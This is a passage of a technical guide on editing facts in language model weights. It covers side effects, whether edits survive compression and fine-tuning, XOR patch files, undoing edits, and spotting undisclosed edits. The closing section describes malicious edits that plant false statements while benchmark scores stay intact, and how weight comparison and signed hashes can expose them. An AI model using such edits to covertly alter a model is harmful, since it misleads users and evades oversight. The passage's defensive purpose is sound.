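Putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", worked better than editing the weights. It scored 29 points higher than ROME on LLaMA and more than 10 points higher on GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion weights.

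A newer study by Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, measured two kinds of ripple effect together for five editing methods on GPT-J. On average, the methods changed 62.5 per cent of the facts that should have changed, but lost 64.7 per cent of the facts that should have stayed the same. AlphaEdit changed more of the facts it should have than ROME did (66.8 per cent against 60.5), but also lost more of the facts it should have kept (71.2 per cent against 65.9).

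Huang and colleagues argue that the two effects are linked because both come from the same change to the matrix. They found that facts with keys close to the edited one were more likely to change, whether or not they should have. Moderate closeness helped related facts follow the edit. When the keys were very close, fewer facts followed correctly, because one change to the matrix could not easily give each fact a different new answer. These findings are correlations, but they are what we would expect from the interference formula.

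Their own method chooses new values for the edited fact and its neighbours together. Before changing any weights, it checks whether those values would produce the intended words, and it abandons the edit if too many would not. They report improvements of at least 7 per cent on both measures. Refusing an edit is a sensible option that most editing methods lack, but the patcher must then correct the fact some other way.

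### Everything else the model says

An edit can also change the model's answers on unrelated subjects. The simplest check is to save the original model's answers to a fixed set of prompts and compare them with the edited model's.

Comparing probabilities is more sensitive. Suppose the original model gives "Tashkent" a probability of 0.9 as the capital of Uzbekistan and the edited model gives it 0.6. Both models answer "Tashkent", so a comparison of answers finds no change. KL divergence does register it. With all other words grouped together, it is

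0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.23

Jeong and colleagues measured this on unrelated prompts after making 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B. The average divergence at the answer position was 1.13 for KLOD, 4.81 for AlphaEdit and 10.14 for LocFT-BF, an earlier fine-tuning method. Even the lowest of these is about five times the divergence in the Tashkent example.

General benchmarks can miss changes in a model's unrelated predictions. After 3,000 ZsRE edits with LocFT-BF, the model's average on five general tests fell only from 62.11 to 62.10 per cent, but only 51 per cent of its predictions on unrelated prompts matched the original model's. After the CounterFact edits, another method, UltraEdit, lowered the model's benchmark score by little more than one point but left only 6 per cent of the unrelated predictions unchanged.

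A benchmark average is still worth checking because it shows whether the model has collapsed. But a patcher also needs prompts closer to the edit, such as other questions about the same subject and texts that need the same words. Texts of the second kind exposed most of the damage from Output Vector Editing.

### What 4-bit rounding does to an edit

A model that passes these tests may not be the one people use. Many users run a compressed copy, in which each weight takes up 4 bits instead of 16. Four bits can represent only 16 values. If these are evenly spaced from −0.08 to 0.08, the step between neighbouring values is

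0.16 / 15 ≈ 0.0107

Suppose an edit adds 0.002 to every weight in a row of W₂. A weight rounds to a different level only if the addition moves it past the midpoint between two levels. If the original weights are spread evenly between levels, this happens to 0.002/0.0107, or about 19 per cent of them. Each of those weights moves by a full step of 0.0107, more than five times the intended amount. The other 81 per cent round to the same value as before.

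The average change is still 0.19 × 0.0107 ≈ 0.002, so rounding does not remove 81 per cent of the edit. W₂ adds up the contributions of many neurons, which lets the rounding errors partly cancel. With 6,400 equally active neurons and independent errors, the change in the row's output would typically miss its target by only about 2.6 per cent. With 64 active neurons, it would typically miss by 26 per cent.

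This calculation doesn't show that a real edit will survive compression, so the patcher has to test the compressed copy. A rank-one edit changes some weights far more than others, and a few strongly active neurons may account for most of its effect. Compression also alters the other layers, so the key that reaches the edited matrix differs slightly from the one the patcher used. Real compression methods also choose their levels separately for small groups of weights.

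Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, made edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 50 and combined them with two methods of 4-bit compression, AWQ and GPTQ. They tried compressing the model after editing and before it. When they compressed first, they had to decompress the model, edit it and compress it again, so the edited weights ended up compressed either way. LoRA here means edits made by training LoRA adapters. These percentages for edit success are calculated from the error rates they report.

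| | AWQ, better order | AWQ, other order | GPTQ, better order | GPTQ, other order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 93 | 92 | 84 | 81 |
| Fine-tuning | 99 | 95 | 79 | 43 |
| LoRA | 100 | 92 | 58 | 21 |

Edits survived AWQ compression well whether the model was edited before or after it was compressed, but GPTQ damaged them much more. GPTQ generally worked better when editing came first, and AWQ when compression came first. A publisher rarely knows which method users will choose, so it is safer to test several compressed copies before releasing an edited model.

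Facts from the original training seem to survive compression better than edits do. In *UniComp* (2026), 4-bit and similar compression preserved more than 97 per cent of two models' scores on knowledge tests. A compressed model can therefore do well on general knowledge and still have lost some of its edits. Kolbeinsson and colleagues saw the same pattern with pruning, which sets some weights to zero. When they combined MEMIT with a pruning method called Wanda, changing the order of the two steps made no difference to the model's score on a general test but changed edit success by 24 percentage points.

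Kolbeinsson and colleagues also tested unlearning, which aims to remove knowledge rather than replace it. They used multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity, where guessing would score 25 per cent. After unlearning with RMU and compression with AWQ, the model scored 27 or 28 per cent depending on the order, so unlearning worked in either order. With GPTQ compression, the order changed the score by 18 points, and unlearning generally worked better before compression. They call the test an imperfect measure of unlearning. A low score does not show that the information has gone, and they did not test whether further training could bring it back.

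### What fine-tuning does to an edit

People who download a model often train it further. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) edited several models and then fine-tuned them on material unrelated to the edits, mostly common-sense questions. The table shows the success rate, in percent, of 1,000 AlphaEdit edits on ZsRE questions. In this table, LoRA is a way of fine-tuning the edited model, not of making the edits.

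| | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 99.3 | 84.7 | 99.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 93.1 | 54.5 | 24.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 93.2 | 50.5 | 24.4 |

Full fine-tuning left GPT-J's edits almost intact but removed most of the edits in the other two models. Larger batches of edits were also more fragile. After 10,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J, LoRA fine-tuning reduced edit success from 96.6 to 66.5 per cent, compared with a fall from 99.1 to 84.5 per cent after 1,000 edits.

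AlphaEdit's edits were usually easier to erase than MEMIT's. Cheng and colleagues suggest this is because AlphaEdit writes in directions that ordinary text hardly uses, so nothing in fine-tuning protects the edits. That may be part of the answer, but a basic training step changes a matrix only along the keys of the training text, so it should also leave unused directions mostly alone. Another possible explanation is that fine-tuning changes earlier layers, so the edited subject produces a different key.

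One of their experiments fits this second explanation. When they fine-tuned only the layers of Llama 2 that they had not edited, the success rate of 1,000 CounterFact edits still fell from 100 to 60 per cent, so an edit can evidently fail even if the matrix that contains it does not change. Fine-tuning only the edited layers reduced the rate to 58 per cent.

The paper also concludes that both of these methods remove more edits than fine-tuning every layer, but this is doubtful. The comparison assumes that 91 per cent of edits still worked after fine-tuning every layer, whereas the paper's main results for the same model, editing method and number of edits give 49 to 57 per cent.

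Erasing an edit doesn't necessarily restore the old answer. One model's original answer for where the engraver Laurent Cars had worked was Paris, and an edit changed it to Philadelphia. Fine-tuning then changed it to London. Someone who fine-tunes a model to remove a suspicious edit may therefore replace one false statement with another.

*Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) reports that models kept about 80 per cent of their original facts after each of four kinds of fine-tuning, and a smaller share of their edited ones. Original facts also survived compression better than edited ones.

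The safest order is probably to fine-tune first, then edit, then compress, and to repeat the tests on the final copy. A publisher can't make other people follow this order but can publish the list of corrected facts with test questions for each. Someone who fine-tunes the model can then see which edits have failed and redo them.

### Patch files

A publisher can distribute an edit without distributing the whole model. For a ROME edit, the patch file needs to contain only the column and the row. For GPT-2 XL, these take up 16 kilobytes at two bytes per number, compared with about 20 megabytes for the edited matrix.

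This saving shrinks as the number of edits grows. Each fact that MEMIT writes into one of GPT-J's matrices can add a column and a row to the patch, 20,480 numbers in all. Beyond about 3,300 facts, sending the whole edited matrix takes less space.

The smallest patches so far are for models whose weights are single bits. Saravanan (2026), in *Bankai*, describes patches of about one kilobyte for Bonsai 8B, a model with 8.2 billion such weights. Each bit gives the sign of a weight, and groups of 128 weights share a number that sets their size. A patch flips chosen bits using XOR, an operation that changes a bit wherever the patch has a 1 and leaves it alone wherever the patch has a 0:

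| | Bits |
|---|---|
| Original weights | 1 0 1 1 |
| Patch | 0 1 1 0 |
| Patched weights | 1 1 0 1 |
| Patched weights after the same patch again | 1 0 1 1 |

Each Bankai patch flips whole rows of 4,096 bits, so applying it twice restores the original exactly. The patch only has to list the rows it flips, and three numbers totaling 12 bytes identify each row. The main patch flips 93 rows, or 1,116 bytes of row identifiers, although the readable text file that lists them is somewhat larger. The patched model runs at the same speed as the original.

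To find a patch, the search program flips a likely row and measures how much higher the model scores the right token than a particular wrong one. It keeps the flip if the gain on the target questions outweighs any harm on a few control questions. Otherwise, it flips the row back.

A patch trained on six questions mostly memorised them. On 90 new variations, it fixed two answers and broke five. Training on 60 questions worked better. On 30 new questions, the number of right answers rose from 13 to 17, and no right answers became wrong. This is encouraging, but four corrections are not much evidence. The test also compared only two tokens, and that comparison can improve while the written answer stays wrong. One patch made the model rank 56 above 54 as the product of 7 and 8, but the model's written answer changed from 320 to 64.

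*Neagari*, a follow-up by another developer, sbenjam1n, found less benefit. Patches for Bonsai 8B made no statistically significant difference on any of four benchmarks. On a smaller model, a patch trained on two text-extraction tasks corrected only 6 of 78 new failures, all in the same two subject areas as the training examples. Of 2,252 flips that the search had accepted, 99.96 per cent changed none of the model's top predictions on the test questions. The file format works, but the search is still poor at finding useful patches.

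Patches can also interfere with each other. Saravanan combined an arithmetic patch and a calculus patch that had no rows in common. The order of application made no difference, and removing both restored the original weights. But on its own, the calculus patch had greatly strengthened the model's preference for the right answer on one derivative, and adding the arithmetic patch cancelled that improvement.

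A patch file should identify the exact weights it was made for. Saravanan's format gives the model's name, but that can stay the same when the files change. A hash, which is a short code calculated from every byte of a file, would be safer because changing even one byte almost certainly changes the code. Checking the hash would also prevent someone from accidentally removing an XOR patch by applying it twice.

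### Going back to the original

Ordinary weights are harder to restore than single bits. Subtracting an edit's change may not restore the exact old values, because the computer rounds after each step. Suppose it keeps three significant figures and an edit adds 0.005 to a weight of 0.998. The sum is 1.003, which rounds to 1.00. Subtracting 0.005 then gives 0.995, not 0.998.

One such error is harmless, but a matrix has millions of weights, and the errors can build up if people add and remove edits repeatedly. The simplest solution is to keep the original file, or at least the original of every matrix the edit changes. XOR would also work on ordinary weights if the patch recorded every bit that differed between the old and new files. Since a ROME edit can change every number in a matrix, that patch might take up little less space than the original matrix.

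Removing one edit from a series takes more care. Each ROME edit depends on the ones before it, so taking out the third of ten can disrupt the seven that followed. The patcher should restore the original weights and reapply the other nine edits. This requires a record of each edit, including its prompt, new answer, layer and settings.

None of this helps with copies that other people have already compressed or fine-tuned. Subtracting the patch from a 4-bit copy won't reverse the rounding, so those users need a new copy made from the restored original.

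### Finding an edit that nobody disclosed

The same methods can insert false or harmful statements. Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *EditRisk-Bench* that malicious edits can change a model's answers while largely preserving its general abilities, so ordinary benchmarks are unlikely to reveal the edits.

Detection is much easier with a trusted copy of the original model, because an investigator can subtract each original matrix from its counterpart in the suspect model. If only one matrix differs, and every row of the difference is a multiple of the same row, the change looks like a single ROME edit. A batch of MEMIT edits would leave a more complicated difference in several neighbouring layers, and full fine-tuning would usually change matrices throughout the model.

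The difference between the original and edited weights can also help identify the subject of the edit. Multiplying it by the key for a name gives the amount by which the edit changed that name's value. This is the full intended change for the edited subject and should be close to zero for most other names. An investigator with a list of likely names can rank them by the size of this change and question the model about those at the top. Names with keys similar to the subject's will also rank highly, so a high rank doesn't prove that a name was the subject.

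Without the original weights, the investigator has to find signs of an edit in the suspect weights alone. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* studies this problem. A ROME edit adds multiples of one row to all the rows of a matrix, which makes the rows slightly more alike. If the edit is large enough, this shared pattern may stand out, and removing it may undo most of the edit. But ordinary training also produces strong shared patterns, so removing one could harm the model's performance.

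Preventing undisclosed changes is easier than finding them later. A publisher can calculate a hash for each model file and sign the list of hashes with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the list came from the publisher and that the files still match it. Even a one-bit edit would make this check fail.

A valid signature shows who approved a file, but it doesn't show whether the model's answers are true. It also doesn't cover compressed or fine-tuned copies, because their bytes differ from the original's. Whoever makes such a copy has to sign it separately and should state which original it came from and which edits it contains. Saravanan recommends similar records for XOR patches, including who made each one and which questions the search used.
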